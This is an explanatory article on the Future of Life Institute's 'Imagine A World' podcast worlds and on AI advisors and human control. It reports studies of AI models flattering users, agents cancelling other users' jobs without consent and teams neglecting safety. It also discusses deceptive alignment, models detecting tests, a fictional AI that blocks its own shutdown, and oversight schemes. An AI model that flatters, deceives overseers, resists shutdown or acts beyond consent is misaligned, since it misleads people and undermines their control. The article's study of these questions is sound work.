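# AI advisors and human control in the "Imagine A World" podcast

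## The contest, the podcast and its eight imagined worlds

*Imagine A World* (2023) is an eight-episode podcast about hopeful futures with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is produced by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation concerned with both the dangers and the benefits of powerful technologies. In 2022 FLI held a contest in which people invented a world set in 2045, and in the podcast Guillaume Riesen interviews the winners about their entries. FLI calls each entry, with its history, stories and institutions, a worldbuild.

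Several of these worlds contain AI advisors, which are AI systems that gather information and recommend actions to a person, a group or a government. Whoever receives the advice formally still makes the decision. How much control this gives them depends on whether they can judge the advice and could manage without it, and the podcast's guests give different answers. The question matters for human agency, which is people's ability to set their own goals and to make, understand and reverse the decisions that affect them.

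### The contest

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the contest on 1 January 2022 and took entries until 15 April, with a purse of up to $100,000. In its launch post, FLI promised $20,000 to the winner, $10,000 to each of two entries in second place, $2,000 to each of five in third and $1,000 to each of ten in fourth. The judges could award up to five more prizes, of up to $2,000 each, for anything they liked. To encourage collaboration, FLI offered larger prizes to larger teams. A team of five would get double, so each member would receive two fifths of a lone winner's prize if they split it evenly.

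The judges picked 20 finalists, the public had a month to comment, and the judges then ranked the finalists with access to the comments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries took part.

An entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in gross domestic product, for every year. The second was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about one day in somebody's life in 2045. The third was answers to fourteen questions, most with a limit of 250 words. FLI asked, for instance, how the world had avoided an AI arms race, who held decision-making power in the United States, the European Union and China, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live. The last part was a piece of art, music or video.

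Every world also had to fit a set of ground rules. By 2045, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years and is changing one sector of the economy after another. In an earlier Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast episode, *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Yelizarova, who worked on the contest with Aguirre at FLI, defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising fast. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the world is not a dystopia.

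The world also had to be plausible and "aspirational", which Aguirre explained as a world "that we would like to inhabit". Yelizarova argued that such a world is harder to invent than a bad one, because describing a good future in detail requires answers to the problems that stand in its way. FLI hoped to find policy ideas among those answers.

### How the rules shaped the answers

FLI required entrants to assume that people had stayed in charge. One of its fourteen questions asked how, given the risks of very powerful systems, AGI in their world had stayed "safe and controlled, at least so far". Aguirre told listeners that entrants had to work out how humanity kept control of AGI, and through which events and institutions. Contestants could include accidents and scares, as the team behind the winning world Core Central did, but not a permanent loss of human control. Because the contest ruled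 that out, the fact that all eight winning worlds turn out tolerably well for humans is not evidence that things will go that way, or even that the winners expect them to. The entries are more informative about how people might keep control, because each author had to name an arrangement for doing so and follow it through two decades of invented history.

Some readers of the launch post thought the contest's rules could not all be true at once. One expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI, and a total transformation of the world at about the same time. On this view, the familiar balance of power between the US, the EU and China would be gone five years after AGI. Another reader worried that stories set in the world the rules described would teach people wrong assumptions.

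A commenter who had helped to set the rules replied that FLI wanted the scenario to be interesting "but not too interesting". FLI had changed one thing, AGI, and kept much of the rest of the world as it was, without claiming that this was the most likely outcome. The commenter also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave about a 20% chance of a takeoff lasting more than 60 months. By that estimate, the setting had roughly a one-in-five chance before accounting for FLI's added requirements of peace and a bright future. Another reader suggested that the setting could still be plausible if the great transformation comes seven years after the first system that deserves the name AGI, because a story set five years after AGI would then take place two years before the transformation.

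The winners also found the rules difficult. Mako Yass, who took first prize, says in the *Imagine A World* episode on To Light that he entered after seeing other people explain how impossible the specification was. He thought their argument was good but had holes. Before the contest, he could see no solution to the geopolitical side of AI. The offer of a bounty led him to a possible one, though he does not guarantee that it would work.

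Michael Vassar is much more skeptical of his own entry, Hall of Mirrors. In its *Imagine A World* episode, he calls his world fairly close to a best case and gives a more than 70% chance that its social system would fall apart well before reaching that point. He finds it "extremely contrived" that AGI arrives even as fast as it does in his story and that humanity handles it carefully enough to survive. He guesses that AGI will come much more slowly.

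Lara Mani studies how to communicate catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge. In the *Imagine A World* episode on Core Central, she recalls that some of her team of seven, who all work on risk, had hardly ever tried to imagine these futures hopefully, and that they held back for much of the process. Much of the optimism on the show was therefore there because the contest asked for it.

### Why so many entries had AI assistants

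In the *Imagine A World* episode on Computing Counsel, Riesen says that AI assistants were "one of the more common features in the submissions we received". He gives no count, so this is only his impression of the entries. In *Coming Soon*, the Future of Life Institute's trailer for the series, the narrator lists "how trusted AI advisors could reshape our economy" among the topics.

The contest rules may partly explain the use of AI advisors. Contestants had to bring a system at least as capable as a human into every sector of life and still leave people in charge. An advisor meets both requirements because it can be that capable while people still make the decisions.

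FLI had held a similar worldbuilding exercise in 2019, the Augmented Intelligence Summit, for 40 or 50 people. Aguirre describes its ground rules as much like those of the contest. That group also came up with AI assistants. Theirs had a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation that a doctor or a lawyer has to act in the client's interest, and could not secretly work for another company. Aguirre says the idea has since led to two published papers, and that he doubts FLI would have thought of it without the exercise.

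### The series, its host and the eight worlds

Riesen says little about himself on air. He mentions a background in neuroscience and cognitive science in the conversation about Core Central, and elsewhere an interest in virtual reality and creative projects of his own. He says that "we" ran the contest, so he is not an outside journalist. He usually begins an episode by narrating an overview of the world, then asks what it is like to live there, goes through its problems, compares it with films and novels, and ends by asking what the guest hopes will come of it.

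The table follows the show notes of the Future of Life Institute, except for two of the prizes.

| Release (2023) | World | Prize | Guests | What the team imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Peace Through Prophecy | Second | Jackson Wagner, Holly Oatley | New forms of government, with help from AI, give small communities more power |
| 5 September | Crossing Points | Third | Elaine Czech, Vanessa Hanschke | New technologies reach people whom their designers had overlooked |
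| 12 September | Core Central | Second | John Burden, Henry Shevlin, Lara Mani | One branching AGI system serves every government and draws them towards union |
| 19 September | Digital Nations | Third | Conrad Whitaker, Tracey Kamande | People join nations without territory, alongside "digital persons" whom humans raise like children |
| 26 September | To Light | First | Mako Yass | Frightening test results push the world into an alliance to build a safe AGI |
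| 3 October | AI for the People | Third | Chi Rainer Bornfree | Randomly chosen citizens make laws, and AI lets humans talk with animals |
| 10 October | Hall of Mirrors | Third | Michael Vassar | Narrow AI splits society into media bubbles while the only AGI stays in quarantine |
| 17 October | Computing Counsel | Third | Mark L. | A group of AI advisors works around each person |

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) statements differ on which prize Crossing Points won. The show notes and FLI's *Imagine A World* (2023) page for the episode list it as a second-place entry, but the spoken introduction places it third. There were only two second prizes, and they went to Peace Through Prophecy and Core Central. Core Central's prize is supported by *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where most of its team worked. Crossing Points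 must therefore have come third. The same reasoning settles the place of Digital Nations, whose prize is missing from the show notes.

### Fiction, opinion and the age of the interviews

The guests describe how their invented worlds work and also give their views on the real one, sometimes in the same answer. The two can conflict. Mark L., for example, repeatedly tells listeners not to try a method of controlling AI that features in his own story. Every episode includes a statement that the ideas should not be taken as FLI's positions. It is sometimes unclear who said what, because the automatic transcripts mostly leave the speakers unnamed and misspell even the host's name ("Guillaume Reason").

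Contestants submitted their entries by April 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to systems of this kind. Their worlds therefore contain guesses about AI advisors from before most people had used anything like one. ChatGPT was brand new when the interviews took place, and in them some contestants are already revising their guesses. Riesen tells Mark L. that he can picture an internet rewritten for each reader much better than he could "a few weeks ago", because he has been playing with ChatGPT so much. Mark L. replies that it is more capable than he would have expected, and predicts that people will tire of its "soulless voice" within weeks or months, until an upgrade amazes them again. Vassar mentions GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, as recent news.

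### AGI, narrow AI and alignment

The podcast's host and guests use the term AGI slightly differently. Yelizarova defines it as a system at least as good as a human at every task, while Riesen, in the To Light episode, defines it as one more capable than a human at all tasks. The contest uses the lower standard. Even at that level, an ordinary client would struggle to check the system's advice, because it would match human experts in every field.

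Narrow AI is AI that is strong at some tasks but lacks the full range of human abilities. Riesen offers chess and driving as examples, but Vassar objects that he uses the term much more broadly. He counts the GPT models as narrow, although he considers them at least pretty good at most tasks that people think of as intellectual. In the 2045 he imagines, their successors can do so much that most people vaguely take them for general intelligence. An advisor that talks competently about both medicine and money would still count as narrow AI under Vassar's definition.

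Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Riesen divides the problem in two. The technical part is making a system follow a given goal reliably, without twisting it the way an evil genie twists a wish. The other part is choosing the goal. Yass would leave much of that choice to the machine, which should look at humans and animals, figure out what they want and do it. When Riesen asks what happens if those wants conflict, Yass points to cooperative bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different aims can reach agreement, but later says the theory needs a lot more work. An advisor to a government has to deal with such conflicts much more than an advisor with one client does.

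## Computing Counsel: a group of AI advisors around each person

In Computing Counsel, each person in 2045 has several AI advisors that find information, recommend purchases and help with their projects. Mark L., a machine learning expert who also writes fiction, wrote the two short stories and worked out the timeline with Natalia C., a biological anthropologist. Patrick B., a mechanical engineer, made the art. All three belong to a weekly club where members discuss their creative work. Mark L. told the Future of Life Institute that the club probably gave them the idea of people working in small groups with AIs.

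### Filters that replace advertising

The advisors grow out of something like today's ad blockers. Advertisers and filters try to outdo each other for years, and the filters win. When a filter buys trousers for its owner, it asks other people's filters what their owners bought and how that turned out, without learning who those owners are. It then does what Mark L. calls a Bayesian update, starting with an estimate of the chance that its owner will be satisfied with a particular pair and revising it according to how well the reports fit satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

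Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the buyer will be pleased. It then receives reports that are four times as likely if the buyer will be pleased as if the buyer will not. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If the filter receives an advert instead, it multiplies the odds by one and the chance stays at 50%, because the company would show the same advert whether or not the trousers suited this buyer.

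Websites can no longer support themselves with advertising, because the filters ignore adverts and people never see them. Mark L. grants that adverts do one useful job, telling people that a product exists, but a filter that looks for products can do that too. Riesen remarks that the filter has become the advertising system. Mark L. agrees and calls it "supercharged word of mouth".

The obvious way for a company to cheat is to plant false reports. A planted report should count for no more than an advert, because the company would send it either way, but the filter can only discount it if it detects that the report is planted. If the filter treated two planted reports as independent, each with the same factor of four, they would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Anonymity protects the buyers but makes the fraud harder to spot. Mark L. does not explain in the interview how the filters would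 deal with this.

Much of the economy in Mark L.'s imagined world depends on the advisors' filters. In the story, poor people have so little money left that corporations lobby for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, hoping to collect more of it than they pay in. In his example, a company that makes up 20% of the economy gains if it captures 40% of the payments. The plan backfires because the filters send customers to whoever makes the best product, who might be a neighbor who sews very good trousers. He accepts that a single dominant corporation would mean "game over" for this mechanism.

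### Pages written for one reader

With the old websites gone, people who want to learn something ask an advisor. The advisor gathers the information and writes a page for each person, tailored to what that person already knows and wants to find out. Riesen asks how readers would notice a small mistake if they had nothing to compare the page with. Mark L. says the team had not specifically tried to address this. He suggests that at least two parts of the system, perhaps one skeptical and one enthusiastic, would ideally have competing incentives to get things right, so that one of them would notice an error and tell the reader.

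This might catch some errors, but readers would lose a check they now provide for each other. When thousands of people read the same encyclopedia article, one who knows the subject can correct it for the rest. If every page has a single reader, the expert never sees the page that misled someone else. Each reader then depends on the skeptical subsystem having good sources of its own and not sharing the other subsystem's mistakes. Mark L. himself says it is "not an easy problem to solve".

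### A parliament inside each advisor

The design of the advisors also relies on competing parts. Early in the story, developers control AI systems with a "death drive", a method that Mark L. warns listeners against. It gives the systems a strong urge to destroy themselves, which must be constantly counteracted. A system that goes rogue is supposed to lose whatever holds this urge back and shut itself down. One flaw the story explores is that a system may mistake similar systems for part of itself and destroy them.

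Later advisors each consist of several subsystems that compete to decide what the advisor does next. Mark L. calls this a parliament, though he finds it more biological than governmental. He drew partly on his understanding of bird brains as clusters that each handle different activities and communicate with each other, and partly on *Crystal Society*, a novel by Max Harms in which four minds fight for control of one AI. Unlike the minds in the novel, the subsystems in a parliament are not sentient.

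Riesen asks what stops one subsystem from winning permanently. Mark L. says preventing this would take a well-designed feedback mechanism, which he does not think he could design. He suggests that a subsystem might tire after exerting itself, as he imagines a brain region doing, and have to let others decide. The chips in his story also cannot alter themselves and are hard to copy, so a subsystem cannot easily overwrite its rivals with copies of itself. He then calls this "sort of a hand wave", and he has no good answer for what happens if one subsystem gets a little smarter than the rest and takes over their goals.

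Each person has several advisors, which are meant to provide a second layer of control. If one of them starts grabbing resources it does not need, the others notice, resist and punish it. An advisor that expects this behaves well from the start, and might even remove one of its own subsystems if that subsystem was misleading it.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, look after safety as well in a team as they do individually. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at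 least 27 people at $4,000 each. With $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured how many of the sepsis cases each program caught.

They gave the job to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model, and repeated each set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tried, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. These gaps were a poor guide to the results on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points.

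Making the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it when they did. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences account for 84% of the gap in that task, though the link was much weaker in the news task. Agents tended to stick to the part of the job the manager assigned them.

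Mark L.'s advisors might do better than the agents in the experiment, which were cooperative and identical. His advisors have an incentive to catch each other, and the AIs in his world deliberately avoid becoming copies of one another. But he also assumes that bad behaviour "becomes apparent" to the other advisors, and in the experiment it often did not, because no agent looked for it. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any agent's work. In Computing Counsel, such an agent would be a good candidate for the kind of takeover that the parliaments are meant to prevent. The person could do the job instead, but would then need to understand what the advisors were doing.

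### Is the human at the helm?

Riesen asks whether people in this world still contribute anything, or whether the AIs are just letting them have their fun. Mark L. replies that humans "aren't needed to do most of the intellectual endeavors". But he says every group of AIs that pursues something has a human at its centre, because of how people built the AIs and what the AIs care about. He first compares the human to the corpus callosum, the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain, then changes the comparison to the frontal lobe because the corpus callosum does not guide anything. The advisors try to satisfy people's desires, he says, "but the human is still at the helm".

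If the design works, it explains why the AIs do not discard people, but it does not show that people still make decisions. An advisor that exists to satisfy its owner needs an owner with desires, and an owner who approves every recommendation unread meets that need as well as one who argues. Similarly, a British bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, but the monarch does not decide what is in it. Mark L.'s example of good advice involves a drink so perfectly tailored to one person that the person might live on it. The advisor points out that people need nutrition, the person says "okay, yeah, sure", and the drink becomes imperceptibly worse and much healthier. The outcome is sensible, but the advisor noticed the problem, solved it and arranged the change, while the person only agreed.

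The claim also assumes that the builders solved the alignment problem by making the AIs care about the right things. By 2045, people in the story have come to see the AIs as persons who deserve consideration. Mark L. admits that creating beings to be servants is "fraught with moral problems" that the team did not explore. If the AIs were free to choose other work, the arrangement that keeps humans at the centre could end.

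Serving people's desires is a particular problem when something else can shape those desires. In Computing Counsel, AI-generated entertainment fits each viewer so well that some people cannot stop watching, a condition called art paralysis syndrome. Mark L. pictures this entertainment as something like a Netflix series. He had read an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about superstimuli, things that trigger a natural appetite more strongly than anything in nature. He had in mind its example of people who played the video game World of Warcraft until they died. He reasons that if a game can do that, art that a machine optimises hard enough for one viewer might do it more often.

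A movement of "neo-ascetics" forms to resist this. Mark L. likens its members, who do not oppose technology as such, to people who install ad blockers. They later adopt a neurochemical treatment that changes what a person wants. It can cure art paralysis, and the ascetics use it to remove their sex drive. Some members of the art club objected that people would never agree to that. Riesen asks why the ascetics should remove that desire and keep the desire to be ascetic, and Mark L. says he cannot answer. An advisor told to satisfy its owner cannot settle the question either, because the owner would be satisfied whichever desire was removed.

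### Flattery and dependence in real use

Something milder than art paralysis is already measurable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them too much. They compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. In one set of 2,000 cases from an online forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The models are old by now, since the tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

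The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and the others used one instructed to treat it as unjustified. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

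Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they rated the flattering and the critical AI as equally objective. In another of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery swayed them just as much.

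This is a problem for the filters in Computing Counsel, which predict whether their owner will be satisfied. Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of the quality of trousers, since the buyer soon finds out whether they fit, but it can be a misleading measure of advice about a quarrel. If the filters pooled people's satisfaction with their advisors as they do with trousers, they would tend to recommend advisors that flatter. A skeptical subsystem would help only if its success depended on something other than the owner's approval.

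In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in ordinary AI use. They had an AI model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, by whether they could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers, stresses in its summary of the study that AI's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

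Some of the conversations look like an unhappy version of Computing Counsel. Some people asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Others sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written, and later expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me". The study followed conversations rather than people, so it cannot show how many users became dependent over time or whether the assistant caused the dependence.

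Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but it was well below average where they had acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. Pooled reports of the kind Mark L. imagines would therefore catch mistakes people come to regret but tend to miss those they never discover.

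Sharma and colleagues consider losing a skill to an AI advisor disempowering when people need that skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgment. Their example of a loss that isn't disempowering is somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. Myra Cheng, who led the flattery study, worries that people will lose a skill they do need, dealing with difficult social situations. Skills fading with AI use also came up in the Future of Life Institute's episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)* (2026), which has a chapter called "Human use and atrophy". Sourbut, a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, discusses AI tools meant to strengthen people's own judgment, such as collective fact-checking and scenario planning. Tools like these leave more of the thinking to the user than an advisor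 that gives a finished recommendation.

### Garlic for lunch

Even an advisor that serves its owner perfectly can harm other people. Mark L. imagines somebody who eats garlic for lunch. Other people's advisors learn of it and estimate perhaps a 1% chance of an unpleasant encounter. Their owners have plenty of other friends, so each advisor suggests seeing somebody else. The advice is harmless when only one friend gets it, but all the advisors reason the same way, so nobody wants to see the garlic eater that afternoon.

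Riesen calls this a subtle and insidious form of discrimination, and Mark L. agrees. The garlic eater has not made a bad decision or received bad advice, and may never learn what happened. People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and this discrimination came from many small decisions rather than a single one that could be appealed.

Mark L. hopes that advisors would be fairer than a social credit system, which gives each person a score, though he says he does not know existing systems well. Advisors that know a person thoroughly could weigh the garlic against everything else about that person, or find a friend who cannot smell it. They could also find many more small reasons to stay away. The outcome depends largely on whether advisors look for good matches or only avoid bad ones, and in the lunch example they avoid bad ones. He adds that there will always be someone to advise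 a person on "the least disruptive way to fit in better", and that the garlic eater's own AI might recommend eating less garlic.

Giving everyone that advice would make people more alike. Mark L. borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of a universal culture, in which whatever works best everywhere pushes out local habits, as Coca-Cola displaces green tea or yak's milk. The treatment that changes desires would take this further. He says students already choose hobbies to please universities, and in his world they could use it to make themselves enjoy those hobbies.

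In Mark L.'s story, a group with varied experience is more capable, so the AIs keep themselves different from each other and steer their owners towards unusual hobbies. This would preserve variety, although the advisors would choose much of it. Mark L. cannot say whether this push for diversity would be stronger than the pressure to conform. He hopes so, partly for the sake of "entertainingness".

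## Core Central, To Light and Peace Through Prophecy: AI in public decisions

People can ignore a personal advisor, but they have to live under a law even if the advice behind it was bad. Three of the winning worlds use AI in public decisions. In Core Central, every government uses the same AGI system. To Light relies on one well-tested AGI to give people control. In Peace Through Prophecy, people use betting markets to choose laws.

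### A tree of cores

The Core Central team called its entry "Meraki". According to CSER's summary, the system's hub, also called Core Central, is an underground supercomputer in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It directs continental and regional cores, and other cores specialise in areas such as health, education or the economy. The cores constantly exchange updates and directives, but each largely runs itself because signals take time to cross the world. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, the team explains that even a short delay is "almost agonizingly slow" for a machine this intelligent. The idea of largely independent cores came from octopuses, which have much of their nervous system in their arms.

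Most people rarely notice the cores, which are too alien to talk to. People deal with Avatars, which have more familiar minds and often have bodies and work as teachers, doctors, therapists or diplomats. The Avatars take instructions from the cores, so a patient who asks another Avatar for a second opinion is still consulting the same system.

The branches are meant to protect variety, because the team was concerned, Mani says, that a single approach would overlook differences in regional needs. Riesen asks whether a country's core is loyal to that country when interests conflict. One of the guests is unsure how to answer, then says that the whole system keeps nudging the world towards unity and less inequality. Some of its steps might be unpopular at first but eventually lead society to take a longer view. Each government's advisor therefore also works for everyone else and has plans of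 its own, which a human advisor would have to declare as a conflict of interest.

### Why every government joins

The system visibly raises living standards, so one country after another adopts it, and by 2043 every government uses it. Since the system advises many countries at once, it looks for policies that are fair and helpful to all of them. The guests expect small nations to gain from this, and dictators and historically dominant countries to lose standing.

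A leader who refuses to join the system has to explain to the public why people in neighbouring countries are living better. One guest says he is still unsure how he feels about the gap in power between countries that join and those that don't. Leaving later would probably be harder than refusing at the start, because officials would be out of practice at governing without the system.

The timeline ends in 2045, just before a vote on merging all countries under one world government. Riesen asks what this would change when Core Central is already involved in every country's affairs. The answer is that the vote is "not quite symbolic" and would be like the EU federalising today, with much of the work of joining the economies already done. Voters could still say no, but they would be voting after years of nudges towards yes, and a no would leave Core Central inside every government. The earlier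 decision to let it in was probably more important, and countries made it separately, under pressure from their neighbours' success.

### Checking the plan as well as the goal

In the team's timeline, several scares about runaway AI push the world to invest in controlling it. To illustrate such a scare, one guest recalls a video by the YouTuber Tom Scott about a company whose AI removes unlicensed music from the internet. The AI works out that people also have unlicensed music in their heads, so it erases decades of music from human memory. It also stops anyone from shutting it down, and life goes on without people knowing what they have lost.

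Core Central's safeguard is intent analysis, which means finding out what an AI system intends to do. The guest bases it on the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, in which an aligned system is at least trying to do what people want, even if it doesn't always succeed. Riesen objects that the copyright AI was only trying to remove copyrighted music, as its makers wanted. The guest replies that the analysis has to cover the system's intended actions as well as its goal. The goal of protecting musicians' income would pass, but a plan to destroy neurons in everyone's brain would not, and people could stop it in time.

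Nobody yet knows how to do this, and the guests admit that a system might deceive itself about its intentions. Gradual plans would also be harder to judge than the one in the story. If a system steers countries towards union through many small policy changes, an inspector might approve each of them without objecting to the overall plan.

The speakers also discuss deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to be aligned until it is sure it can stop. One defence is to keep the system unsure whether it is being tested, but this requires people to fool something that may be smarter than they are. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour before release weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

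### Ten thousand overseers

A United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, monitors the cores. Riesen puts its human staff at about 10,000, which would be roughly one for every million people alive in 2045. Its alignment officers make sure Core Central considers the values of many cultures in its decisions.

The agency's independence is a bigger concern than its size. CSER describes it as the first social institution created by an AI system, and some of its officers are Avatars, which take instructions from the cores they are supposed to check.

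The guests say the agency can keep an aligned system on course but cannot align it in the first place, because a system with any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. If one core goes wrong, they expect Core Central to remove it like a cancer. When Riesen asks about a core that only wants to make beautiful music, the guest suggests that it might be given a new role, but wonders how anyone could be sure that a core that has drifted from education to gardening won't drift on to murder. In these examples Core Central judges the individual cores, but a faulty Core Central would be much harder to remove, since every government depends on it.

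Inspecting the cores one by one might also miss problems that appear only when they work together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents in simulated consulting and software firms. The teams were more effective than single agents but less aligned, even though each member had been through alignment training.

### The price of opting out

Core Central collects a lot of personal data, and in the story some of it is leaked for political reasons. The guests find this collection more acceptable because the data go to an alien machine that does not judge people. They also suggest differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so the results reveal very little about any one person.

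One guest had assumed while writing that people could "probably just opt out". But he also says that those who opt in might get more benefits, giving them "quite a lot of incentive" to do so. The people who most need the benefits would then be the least able to refuse. People who opt out could also find the system less responsive to their needs, because it would plan with data from everyone else.

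Some people in the story want independent local AI systems, even though these would be less intelligent. The team treats this wish as a problem to solve, saying that ideally "whatever is causing this desire would be addressed and fixed", and compares these people to secessionist movements in many countries. But the dissenters may benefit everyone else. If they can keep even a mediocre alternative running, others can compare it with Core Central and have something to fall back on.

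People in this world also argue about whether human goods can be measured at all, since the system uses measurements to analyse proposed laws. The guests bring up Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A government that rewards hospitals for short waiting lists, for example, may get hospitals that make it hard to join the list. One guest hopes that a system could "out proxy the proxy" by taking enough things into account. Extra measures help when each covers something the others don't, but they don't help with a value that none of them covers. Human agency could easily be such a value, since a population that accepted every recommendation might look very well governed by most statistics.

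### One shared system or many separate ones

The team centralises only AGI that acts in the world and leaves chatbots and other simple AI widely available. The guests worry that two powerful systems with slightly different preferences could conflict even if both wanted to help, with humanity caught between them.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some evidence on a much smaller version of this choice. It compared one AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. In one task, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%. In another task, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic and rebook the patients they displaced. The single agent managed this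 in 84% of cases and the team in 71%. When groups ordered food or booked trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Some teams failed because most members did nothing. When the budget-sharing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request but often had not read it yet.

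These results favour a shared system, but better procedures closed much of the gap between the teams and the single agent. In the clinic, giving every agent extra instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised the team's success to 95%, above the single agent's. In the budget task, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams of four and eight then beat the single agent, though teams of sixteen did not. Countries with separate AI systems might gain some of these benefits through a treaty that sets priorities and requires the systems to read each other's messages. Core Central's tree resembles a team with a lead, but is far larger than any team in the study.

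The study also shows why a group's total score is a poor guide to control. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with this interference usually scored higher than those without it. A higher total would do little for a country that lost its project this way. Paliskara and colleagues also did not test a single agent with bad aims, which is the main danger of giving the whole world one system.

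Separate agents don't guarantee independent judgment either. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine identical agents each chose between two services without seeing the others' choices. They could complete eight jobs only by splitting up. After learning that one service had recently worked, all nine sometimes chose it and left the other idle. If every country ran its own copy of the same model, the copies could all make the same mistake at once.

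### To Light: an AI that gives control back

Yass's main safeguard comes before the AGI's release. In To Light, researchers learn to find and decode the knowledge inside an AI system. They can then question it without its knowing, so it answers as truthfully as it would answer itself. Yass calls this demoncatting, from "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory". In the Future of Life Institute's episode, Riesen gives the example of a system that expects humans to go extinct within 50 years of its release. Yass hopes such a result would frighten the world into building a safe AGI together.

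Intent analysis looks at what a system plans to do, while demoncatting looks at what it predicts will happen. Demoncatting could therefore catch a system that isn't hostile to people but would destroy their habitat while pursuing another goal, which is the danger Yass worries about most. Because the questions bypass the part of the system that communicates with people, it should also have less opportunity to lie. Yass concedes that this may be very difficult with large language models, which in his view "know how to lie before they know how to care what the truth is". Governments might still be persuaded to act by an alarming answer, but a reassuring one would not prove that the system was safe.

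After the safe AGI arrives, everyone gets an equal share of humanity's future resources and access to the best possible financial advisors. Yass thinks this might keep wealth fairly equal without further redistribution, though he considers the question open. He sums up the idea as "make everyone into a financial advisor", but the plan only gives everyone access to one, and people who just follow good advice may not notice when it gets worse.

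Another technology in To Light prints out a description of a person's deepest wishes. Yass believes that people have little idea what they really want, and recommends the economist Robin Hanson's work on hidden motives. He and Riesen joke about a man who asks to see his wife's deepest desire and finds out that it is cake. A government using this technology would have to decide what to do when the printout differed from what the person said they wanted. Smokers trying to quit may at times want a cigarette more than anything else, but a government that served only their strongest desire would override their choice to quit.

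The same problem affects persuasion. A pill called Brightmoss cures most diseases and greatly extends life, but a few people refuse it. Yass says a good future has to leave room for them, although he sees each death as a tragedy and wants to change their minds. He chose the pill's name to make it less frightening. Nobody forces the refusers to take it, but if an AI knew their deepest wishes, it could find the argument they were least able to resist. They would then need some way to tell whether it had convinced or manipulated them.

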